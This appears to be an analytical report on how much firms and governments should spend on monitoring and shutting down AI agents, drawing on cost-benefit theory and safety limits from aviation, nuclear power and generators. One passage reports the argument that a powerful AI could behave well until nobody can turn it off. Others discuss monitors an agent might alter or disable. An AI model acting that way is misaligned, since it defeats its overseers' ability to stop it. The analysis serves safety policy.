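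The model appears to include the extra safety from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Ten years of spending remove roughly ten times as much risk as one year at the same rate, but they also cost ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel out of the rule of thumb. Without the factor of ten, the product in the baseline is 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's approximation. The spending therefore costs more than it saves at the baseline values, and the best amount is zero.

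Even with the whole cost counted, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, although those estimates reach beyond the next ten years. Spending would also be worthwhile at a 1 percent risk if spending a year's GDP removed more than about four-fifths of the removable risk. But the risk never exceeds 2 percent in the simulated scenarios, and most of them would call for no spending once the whole cost is counted. The finding that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP would no longer hold.

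The model also treats all spending as one activity with a single level of effectiveness. Monitoring and shutdown cost far less than 1% of GDP, and they could be worthwhile even if a very large general programme is not.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They are responding to longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. Longtermists commonly argue that almost any reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth almost any price, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

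Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject the premise, and that the argument proves too much. It would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. They therefore count only people alive now, and estimate an American's risk as follows:

1. They borrow estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10 percent for a catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war.
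2. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 percent.
3. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 percent per decade.
4. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of no more than 9 billion. Each person's risk of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1 percent.

That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley stress that the estimates needn't be accurate because the risk often only needs to exceed some low value, which is the reasoning behind break-even analysis.

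By Ord's estimate, AI alone gives each American a 0.58 percent risk of death per decade. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth $58,000 to each person. Suppose a national system for monitoring and stopping dangerous AI models costs $10 billion a year, or about $300 per American over ten years. It would break even if it removed one two-hundredth of the risk. Even if Ord's estimate is ten times too high, the system would have to remove only one twentieth of the risk.

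Several steps in this argument probably exaggerate the risk over the next decade. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, but some of them might leave most people alive. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, in which case spreading the risk evenly over time puts too much of it in the next ten years.

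They also give a reason to doubt shutdown in particular. They write that AI systems that pursued the wrong goals have so far done little harm because people could turn them off or change what they were rewarded for. A more powerful system could learn that being turned off would stop it from achieving its goal, and so behave well until nobody can turn it off. Shutdown might then fail in the very disasters that make up most of the expected deaths. With a break-even share of one in 200, however, the national system would still pay for itself if it worked in only 5 percent of such disasters. At a tenth of Ord's risk, it would only just break even at that success rate.

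### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A safeguard that passes this test may still be a poor use of money. A commenter raised this objection under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a 2025 forum post about Jones's paper. Jones values a life at $10 million, but the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save lives for far less. The firm spends $1.73 million a year on monitoring and shutdown. At Jones's value, that spending breaks even if it saves one life about every six years. If a charity saves a life for $5,000, the same money could save 346 people each year.

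The commenter still saw strong reasons to invest in AI safety, including the value of future generations and the limits on how much more money the best charities can use. Another participant replied that Jones was showing policymakers what follows from the values they already use, not ranking causes for donors.

I find that reply convincing for governments, up to a point.

A government that pays up to $10 million per life saved by safer roads has no consistent reason to refuse to pay as much per life saved by safer AI. The objection would also rule out most road safety spending. But it is a strong objection for a donor who can send money anywhere.

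A similar point applies within the firm. Suppose the firm could also halve its expected disaster losses by removing the agents' permission to delete backups, at $0.3 million a year. Monitoring and shutdown might still break even, but they would no longer be the first measures to pay for.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations need a finite loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman set out conditions under which the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He had climate change in mind, but the reasoning is general and has four premises:

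1. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them, without any limit. In the usual formula, its value is 1/*c*^η, where *c* is consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have become ten times poorer.
2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, and people have to estimate this from limited data.
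3. That uncertainty produces a heavy tail. Even if growth follows a bell curve, its width is unknown, and averaging over all the possible widths, including very large ones, gives extreme outcomes a probability that falls only slowly.
4. Nothing stops consumption from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

We find what a guaranteed future dollar is worth today by multiplying its value in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding the results. With η at 2, each further tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the dollar's value by 100. The probability shrinks much more slowly, so each step adds more than the one before and the sum is infinite. People today should then be willing to give up almost everything to make sure something is left in the worst futures.

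In Weitzman's result, the expected loss of welfare is infinite even though nobody can lose more than everything they have, because the value of each remaining dollar rises without limit as wealth approaches zero. A Pareto distribution has an infinite mean only if losses can be unlimited.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls tenfold, 1 in 8,000 that it falls a hundredfold, 1 in 27,000 that it falls a thousandfold, and so on, dividing 1 in 1,000 by the cube of the number of tenfold falls. The table starts from average American consumption of $56,000 a year and stops the sum at different points.

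| Worst fall that the analyst allows | Consumption left per year | Value today of a guaranteed future dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $5,600 | $1.10 |
| Hundredfold | $560 | $2.35 |
| Thousandfold | $56 | $39 |
| Ten-thousandfold | $5.60 | About $1,600 |

Nearly everything in the last two rows comes from incomes too low for anyone to survive on. People would die long before their consumption fell to $5.60 a year, and the relevant loss would then be the value of their lives, which cost-benefit analysis treats as finite.

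Weitzman knew this and didn't recommend infinite spending. He included a lower limit on consumption, which he connected to the value people would place on the survival of civilisation, and showed that the answer grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. He concluded that an analysis of catastrophic risk can depend mostly on assumptions about the tail that no data can settle.

### Nordhaus's reply

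William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, when the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

He also found the second condition implausible. It implies that society would give up nearly all its income to remove any chance of total ruin, however tiny, including the chance of a giant asteroid strike. But people accept small risks of death when they drive to work or take slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay, and economists use such choices to estimate a finite value of a statistical life. A defender of Weitzman could say that the end of civilisation is worse than the sum of individual deaths,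 but the theorem would hold only if it were infinitely worse.

Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together, including a failure of policy. Because the climate changes over decades, people could learn that the outlook was worse than they had thought and cut emissions faster. This argument is weaker for AI failures that spread in minutes or hours, but it supports monitoring, which is meant to give people that chance to learn and react.

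### Why the theorem can't set a budget for shutdown

Even someone who accepts the premises of Weitzman's theorem can't use it to decide how much to spend on shutdown. If the expected loss is infinite, any safeguard that removes even a billionth of it is worth an infinite amount. A good monitor, a bad monitor and a lock on the data centre door would all justify unlimited spending, so the firm would have no way to choose among them. Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would justify any sacrifice for a minuscule reduction in risk, and the same objection applies here.

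The analyst has to put a ceiling on the loss to get a usable answer, and the answer then depends largely on that ceiling. Suppose a shutdown lowers the yearly chance of the worst possible disaster by 1 in 100,000. The shutdown is worth $10 million a year if the ceiling is $1 trillion, and $1 billion a year if the ceiling is $100 trillion. The theorem does not show which ceiling to use.

Stopping can also cause extreme losses, for instance when hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on the model that goes offline. If the theorem implies an infinite expected loss from running the system, the same premises imply an infinite expected loss from stopping it, as long as stopping has some chance of leading to ruin. The difference between two infinite losses is undefined, so the theorem favors neither running the system nor stopping it.

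The comparison is possible again if the same finite ceiling applies to the losses a shutdown system prevents and the losses it causes. Suppose a system lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 1 in 10,000, but its own mistakes create a 1 in 50,000 chance of an equally large outage. Overall, it lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar loss by 1 in 12,500, which is worth $80 million a year. If its mistakes instead create a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an outage, the system does $100 million more harm than good each year. Raising the ceiling to $10 trillion makes both figures ten times larger but doesn't change which system does more good than harm.

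## Do limits on harm per unit from other industries carry over to AI?

Aviation, nuclear power and consumer products also cause rare disasters whose exact probability nobody knows. Their regulators often set a per-unit limit, a maximum tolerated rate of harm for each unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, rather than starting from a new break-even analysis for each design. A manufacturer must then show that its design stays below the limit. If AI operators could use such a limit, they would know how reliable their monitoring and shutdown had to be without first estimating the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

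### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system at most about once in a billion flight hours. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA allows milder failures to happen more often.

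| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per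 flight hour.

The limit thus applies separately to each kind of failure, such as a total loss of hydraulic power. The original allowance for all kinds of failure together was 100 times larger.

An aircraft design must do more than meet the numerical limit to be approved. With very few exceptions, no single failure, however improbable, may lead to a catastrophe. Manufacturers must also treat several failures as one unless they can show that the failures are independent. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that a design that meets the limit can still fall short if experience shows that the failure can happen.

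### One damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years

The usual benchmark for American nuclear reactors is one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. In such an accident the fuel overheats and may melt. To estimate a plant's accident rate, engineers list the events that could upset it, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. They work out which further failures would combine with each event to leave the core without cooling, and add up the probabilities of these combinations.

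Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. About half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material inside. Regulators who limit core damage are limiting an event that comes before any harm. Engineers can estimate its rate without predicting the wind direction or how fast people would evacuate.

If all of the world's roughly 440 power reactors were exactly at the benchmark, a core-damage accident would happen about every 23 years. The actual rate has been higher, with at least five power reactors damaged in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, although most of the world's reactors never had to meet American rules. Three of the five were at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami cut off their cooling. If we count Fukushima as a single accident, the rate falls to about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

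Some regulators limit the risk to people directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain considers a nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable above a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

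### A generator that switches itself off

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has proposed requiring new portable generators to emit less carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people can't see or smell, and to switch off automatically when it builds up. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) reports at least 1,332 deaths from generators' carbon monoxide from 2004 to 2021.

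The proposal sets no maximum number of deaths per generator. The law requires the CPSC to find that the risk is unreasonable and that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. The CPSC therefore estimated the benefits and costs for each generator sold, discounting future amounts by 3 percent a year.

| Per generator sold | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $31.53 |
| Redesign and testing | $2.69 |
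| Replacement of gas sensors | $4.41 |
| Value of sales lost to higher prices | $0.22 |
| **Total cost** | **$38.85** |
| Deaths prevented | $221.43 |
| Injuries prevented | $51.41 |
| **Total benefit** | **$272.84** |

The benefit is seven times the cost, so the rule would break even if it prevented only a seventh of the deaths and injuries the CPSC expects. The listed costs don't include generators switching off by mistake, which could matter to someone who relies on one to power medical equipment. But these mistaken shutoffs would have to cost about $234 per generator to cancel out the gain.

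Dividing by the number of generators doesn't affect this result, because costs and benefits shrink by the same factor. The CPSC did need a stable death rate, and it assumed that the long-run rate of deaths and injuries per generator would continue. About 22 million generators were in use in 2022, and an average of 85 people a year died between 2017 and 2019, or roughly four deaths per million generators a year. CPSC staff had investigated nearly all of the 1,332 deaths.

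The CPSC also concluded that a shutoff alone would not protect people well enough. In tests, carbon monoxide levels in the blood usually peaked hours after the generator stopped, so the proposal also limits emissions. Even if 80 percent of new generators already had the shutoff, the benefits of the whole rule would be 3.6 times its costs.

The CPSC opened its proceedings in 2006, proposed limits on emissions in 2016, and added the shutoff to its proposal in 2023. More than a year later, the trade-press article *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking* (Power Progress, 2024) still described the rule as a proposal. So the generator figures are forecasts, whereas the aviation limit has been in use for decades.

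### The conditions behind a per-unit limit

A limit on harm per unit works well when the unit is clear, failures are largely independent, the loss from each failure is bounded, and there is enough data or engineering analysis to estimate the failure rate. The table compares a self-driving car, which is a narrow AI product, with a general model that many companies build into their software.

| Condition | Self-driving car | General model |
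|---|---|---|
| Clear unit | Miles driven | Conversations, tasks and agent-hours give different answers |
| Independent failures | Mostly, apart from faults in shared software | Many copies run on the same weights |
| Bounded loss | Usually a few deaths per crash | Depends on what each application can reach |
| Data or analysis | Crash reports and a human record to compare with | Mostly news reports, for models that soon change |

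A good unit measures the opportunity for harm, which an agent-hour does badly. If a new model finishes the same jobs in half the time and fails just as often per job, its failure rate per hour doubles, although customers are no worse off. If an operator ran nine more agents to check each agent's work, and they caught nothing and caused no new failures, the failure rate per agent-hour would fall by 90 percent, although the checkers prevented no harm.

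Counting tasks avoids both problems, but tasks can differ greatly in size, such as renaming a file and rebuilding a billing system. With deliberate misuse, even the number of attempts is unknown. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more harmful per use, because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

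Aircraft failures are not always independent either. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and regulators then grounded the fleet. Those crashes were more than four months apart, whereas AI agents that share a flaw can all encounter the situation that triggers it within hours of each other.

The bound on losses matters because a limit on frequency controls the expected loss only if the average size of a failure is known. The FAA can use one category for an accident that kills two people and one that kills 300 because an aircraft carries a limited number of people. According to a CPSC (2023) statement on the generator proposal, a quarter of fatal incidents involve several deaths, some of them whole families. Even so, one generator can poison only the people near it. For AI incidents that start at $1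 million and can reach $1 trillion, the same limit of one failure every four years would permit an expected loss of about $0.8 million a year at a tail exponent of 1.5 and $52 million at 0.7.

Self-driving car companies can collect enough data to check a limit on deaths per mile. Mengesha and colleagues count crash filings among the few sources on AI harm that an analyst can use directly. There is slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To be 95 percent confident that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A large fleet can drive that far.

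When testing isn't enough, engineers can sometimes analyse the design instead. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex aircraft system in every state it might enter, so it lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development, in which they write down all the requirements, check that these are complete, and verify that the system meets them. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. Developers could write a complete list of requirements for an agent that handles refunds, but not for a general model that writes software, gives medical information and operates a browser, so this substitute for data isn't available for the general model either.

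### The aviation limit applied to 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If that many ran all year, they would work 30,000 × 8,760 hours, or about 263 million agent-hours. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would then allow about one every four years.

That is the allowance for one kind of failure. If agents had 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, the number regulators assumed for Concorde, the total allowance would be 26 catastrophes a year on a single company's internal platform, which nobody would accept.

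The FAA also describes the limit in words, and the wording carries over to AI better than the number. A catastrophic failure should be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours. Over those 60 million hours, a limit of one in a billion per hour gives a 6 percent chance that a particular kind of catastrophic failure ever happens. The 30,000 agents work 60 million hours in less than 12 weeks. To keep the chance at about 6 percent for a model that stays in use for a year, the limit would have to be four times stricter, or 400 times stricter with 3 million agents.

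Now suppose the agents share a flaw and all 30,000 fail at once. If the operator counts this as one failure, the limit allows it once every four years. If the operator counts it as 30,000 failures, the limit allows it once every 114,000 years. The agent-hours are the same either way, so measuring harm per agent-hour doesn't determine which count is right. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, shows that large groups of agents can go wrong together.

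Under aviation's rule on independence, agents that run on the same weights would count as one component unless the operator could show that they fail independently. Because aviation does not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophe, the operator would need something outside the model to contain the failure, whatever the failure rate.

To be 95 percent confident that its agents meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion agent-hours, an operator would need about 3 billion agent-hours without one. On this platform that would take 11 years, far longer than any model stays in use. For a limit of one per 10 million, six weeks would be enough, which is less time than most aircraft types would need. But if thousands of agents were doing similar work, those six weeks would cover few distinct situations. An agent that had left a hidden flaw in some software would also pass the test,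 because the harm would not yet have appeared.

### When harm per use falls and total harm rises

A limit on harm per unit doesn't limit total harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often Americans turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
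| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The share of harmful responses fell by almost half, but their number rose by two-thirds because there were three times as many conversations. The number would have fallen only if the share had dropped below 20 percent.

These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, which probably overstates the share in ordinary conversations. After allowing for errors in their inputs, they estimated a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10 percent probability that both rose. In the remaining cases the direction was unclear.

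The annual figures also don't show how sharply the assumed share of bad responses fell during 2025. It was about 60 percent until July, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, after OpenAI had updated its models. At 8 percent, even 12 million conversations a year would produce about 1 million harmful responses, fewer than in 2024. Improving a model can therefore reduce the number of harmful responses while its use grows, but a per-unit limit doesn't guarantee this.

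Harm per conversation is the right measure for a customer choosing between two chatbots, but a regulator who wants to know how many people need help should look at total harm. The two measures differ less in aviation, where the number of flights has grown over decades, leaving time to improve safety. If the number of AI agents grows tenfold in a year, the tolerated rate of harm per agent-hour has to fall to a tenth in the same year to keep total harm the same.

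### Limits that tighten as the number of deaths grows

Some regulators limit how often accidents of each size may happen. They plot the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents with at least *N* deaths against *N*, using logarithmic scales, and draw the limit as a falling line. A plant is acceptable if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

If an accident would kill ten times as many people, a slope of −1 requires it to be ten times rarer, and a slope of −2 requires it to be 100 times rarer. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants uses the steeper slope, allowing an accident with at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years and one with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years. In effect, it gives one accident with 1,000 deaths the same weight as 10,000 accidents with ten deaths each, although the smaller accidents would kill 100 times as many people in total.

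A Pareto distribution is also a straight line on this chart, and its slope is minus the tail exponent, so a slope of −1 corresponds to an exponent of 1. If AI accidents had an exponent of 0.7, their curve would fall more slowly than either limit and eventually cross both. In the table, the AI system exactly meets both limits at ten deaths.

| Accidents with at least | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 | AI system with exponent 0.7 |
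|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 deaths | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 10,000 deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 13 million |

For accidents with 10,000 deaths, the system exceeds the first limit by a factor of eight and the Dutch limit by a factor of about 8,000. A regulator who looked only at accidents with about ten deaths would approve it.

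If a shutdown reliably prevented any accident from killing more than 1,000 people, the last row would no longer matter. But accidents killing just under 1,000 people would still be four times too frequent for the first limit and 400 times too frequent for the Dutch one. The operator would also have to make accidents rarer or stop them earlier.

These charts suit heavy-tailed losses better than a single rate does, because they account for the size of the accident. But using them requires estimating the frequency of accidents that have never happened and deciding how strict the line should be. Koessler and colleagues report that the frequency regulators consider acceptable for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

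A chart of this kind also applies to a single site, so ten plants that each just meet the limit cause ten times as many accidents as one. If each company that uses a general model counted as a separate site, 10,000 companies could all comply while the model caused 10,000 times the number of accidents tolerated at one site. One chart for the model and everything built on it would make more sense, but no single company sees all of those uses.

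### Should AI companies set risk thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to decide in advance how much risk to society they will accept. Once a company has built a model, it has strong reasons to judge the model's risk acceptable, and a threshold set earlier makes that judgment harder to justify. Thresholds in common units, such as expected deaths, would also help companies decide how to divide safety spending between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

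They don't yet want any decision to rest on these thresholds alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. For now, they recommend using them mainly to set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before a company has to add safeguards. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model enables a major attack. It expects 20 groups a year to try to misuse the model and its safeguards to block 99 percent of attempts. The model may then raise the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds by at most 0.05 percentage points. The company would look for tests that show when a model is close to that limit.

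If 200 groups try instead of 20, the limit falls to 0.005 points, and the company can't find out how many will try by testing the model's abilities. The threshold at least makes the company write down its guess so that others can dispute it. But it also gives the company a reason to guess low, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors to judge separate steps of an attack.

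Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies setting the acceptable level of risk at all. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations are replacing established thresholds with weaker ones, and justifying this by citing an arms race against China and speculating about human extinction. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis, as an example to follow. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they normally accept in everyday life, about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, with a far lower target for the design. He thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept.

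Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, where they see no reason to exempt general models from existing standards. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

Both papers accept that society should decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate bodies to do this, and ask companies to start experimenting in the meantime. The papers disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues would give the threshold less weight, while Khlaaf and Myers West think a system shouldn't be used in a weapon or a power station unless it can be shown to meet the standard. The second position is more convincing where an established standard already exists, as it does for aircraft and reactors. It is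 less useful for a general chatbot or coding agent, because no earlier standard covers everything such a system does.

### Harm thresholds in law

State laws in the United States do almost the reverse of the aviation rule, specifying how large a harm must be but not how often it may happen. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar in scope. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and New York has since amended the act.

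These figures determine which risks developers must deal with and which incidents they must report. To work out how reliable a shutdown has to be, a developer would also need a limit on how often such a disaster may happen. If California set that limit at once in 1,000 years across all of a developer's models, the law would contain one point on a frequency chart.

The share of expected loss that a $1 billion threshold covers depends on how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is. If losses start at $1 million and are capped at $1 trillion, incidents above $1 billion cause 92 percent of the expected loss when the tail exponent is 0.7, but only 3 percent when it is 1.5. With the heavier tail (0.7), a regulator could ignore the more than 99 percent of incidents that fall below the threshold and still cover most of the expected loss.

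SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related incidents. Suppose the same flaw in a model costs 1,000 companies $5 million each. The total damage is $5 billion, but if each company's loss counts as a separate incident, none comes near the law's damage threshold. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. Those rules also use much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or costs above €100,000.

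Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It groups incidents with a common cause, rates the severity of harm on a five-level scale and escalates the top two levels if the harm crosses borders. Three kinds of event trigger escalation before anyone is hurt: a model assisting with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. SB 53, by contrast, requires death, injury or property damage before the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident.

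The framework was tested on ten incidents and variations of them. Five led to escalation, two to a milder alert and three to no response. It worked best for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots were harder cases. The assessors escalated both after grouping many small harms together, but neither reached the fourth level in any single category of harm, so the outcome depended on how the assessors combined the categories.

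One suggestion for harm that goes on all the time is to watch its rate instead of waiting for an incident. Banks do this with fraud, expecting some losses every month and reacting when they exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot provider could do the same with harmful responses per million conversations. This requires much less than the aviation limit, because the provider doesn't have to know the true level of harm, only measure it the same way each month and notice when it changes. The method suits common harms best, since a disaster that happens once in 50 years has no monthly rate to watch.

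### What AI operators can borrow

The most useful part of the aviation approach for automatic shutdown is its treatment of protective systems, such as those that deal with a fire in the cargo hold. The FAA considers the chance of the fire and the chance that the protection fails together. An AI operator can do the same:

highest tolerable failure rate of the shutdown = tolerated uncontained failures a year / expected failures a year

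The firm with the agents expects two failures a year. If it tolerates one uncontained failure in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, its monitoring and shutdown together can fail to contain only 1 percent of failures. They now fail to contain about half. To be 95 percent confident that it had reached 1 percent, the firm would need 299 successful drills in a row. If the firm reduced failures to one every five years, these safeguards could fail to contain 10 percent of them, and 29 successful drills in a row would be enough.

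Two independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would also reach a combined failure rate of 1 percent. To claim that safeguards are independent, an aircraft manufacturer has to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or a sensor that feeds both systems. The firm would have to check whether its monitor runs on the same model as its agents, reads records the agents can alter, or depends on the same cloud account. If it can't rule these out, it should count the two safeguards as one.

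A shutdown mechanism can also break without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it on most days. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical, and to use regular checks to limit how long the rest go undetected. Suppose the firm's shutdown mechanism breaks on average once in ten years, perhaps because somebody changes a password. It will be out of order about 5 percent of the time if the firm tests it yearly, and 0.4 percent if the firm tests it monthly.

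Aircraft manufacturers may count on a pilot's response only if the pilot gets the right information, has enough time and doesn't need exceptional skill. By that standard, the firm couldn't count on an engineer who receives an unclear alert at three in the morning while damage doubles every ten minutes.

The FAA sets no probability limit for failures of some equipment, such as emergency lighting and the equipment that helps people leave the aircraft. Evacuations differ so much that the FAA found no workable way to calculate the risk from these failures, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The risk from general AI models is similarly hard to calculate. A regulator could require a stop that the agents can't disable, backups that they can't delete and regular tests of both, without first deciding how many catastrophes per agent-hour are acceptable.

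## Why might a company value a shutdown less than society does?

A regulator may have to require a working stop because the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Under the stopping rule, stopping is worthwhile when the loss it averts on average, *p* × *s* × *L*, exceeds its cost, *C*. The calculations so far assumed that the company bears every loss in full, but it can't lose more than it owns. It still bears most of the cost of stopping.

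### What the company can lose

A false stop costs $200,000 at the firm with the agents. The firm pays $40,000 for the investigation and loses $40,000 when customers leave. If it also refunds $70,000 for lost service, it bears $150,000 in all, and people who depend on the service bear the other $50,000. Society's cost is about $160,000, because the $40,000 of business that the firm loses goes to a competitor. These figures are close enough that we keep using $200,000 for both.

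The losses that a stop averts differ far more. If *A* is the most the firm can lose, it gains from stopping only when

*p* × *s* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*) > *C*

Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets, and a shutdown has a 70 percent chance of preventing the whole loss. If the potential loss is $5 million, the firm and society both prefer a shutdown once the probability of a real failure exceeds 5.7 percent. If the potential loss is $500 million, society's threshold falls to 0.057 percent, but the firm's falls only to 0.29 percent because it counts losses only up to its $100 million in assets. At $50 billion, the firm's threshold is still 0.29 percent, which is 500 times society's. A company with $100 billion in assets would have the same threshold as society in all three cases.

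The gap widens if a stop always leaves some damage. If the stop prevents exactly 70 percent of a $500 million loss, $150 million remains and the smaller firm still goes bankrupt. The stop saves society $350 million but saves the firm nothing. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has.

With heavy-tailed losses, much of the damage a shutdown prevents is beyond what a small firm's assets could cover. The table gives the average saving per incident at a tail exponent of 0.7, for losses between $1 million and $1 trillion.

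| Shutdown holds damage to | Saving for society | Saving for a company with $100 billion | Saving for a firm with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $204 million | $99 million | $6.6 million |
| $100 million | $197 million | $92 million | Nothing |

The small firm gains nothing from a $100 million cap because the cap prevents only damage the firm would never have paid for. The firm would still buy the stricter cap of $1 million per incident, although it gets 3 percent of the benefit. The larger company would buy either cap.

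However, even the larger company may spend too little on making the shutdown reliable. If the $100 million cap fails in one in ten large incidents, fixing the fault is worth $19.7 million per incident to society and $9.2 million to the company. If the fix cost $12 million, the company would leave the fault in place. With an exponent of 1.5, the company would get 98 percent of society's saving from the cap, so the conflict of interest would almost disappear.

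The conflict can also get worse during an incident. At an exponent of 1.5, the expected further loss is twice the damage so far. After $10 million of damage, a stop with a 70 percent chance of preventing the rest is worth $14 million to society and $9.6 million to the small firm. After $90 million, it is worth $126 million to society but at most $6.5 million to the firm, which has only $10 million left to lose. At that point, cutting off every customer at a cost of $20 million would benefit society but not the firm.

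Balance-sheet assets are only a rough guide to *A*. A company that expects large future profits loses those too if it fails, so it has more reason to be careful. A start-up about to run out of money has almost nothing to lose, no matter what systems its agents can access.

### Outsiders, hidden failures and rivals

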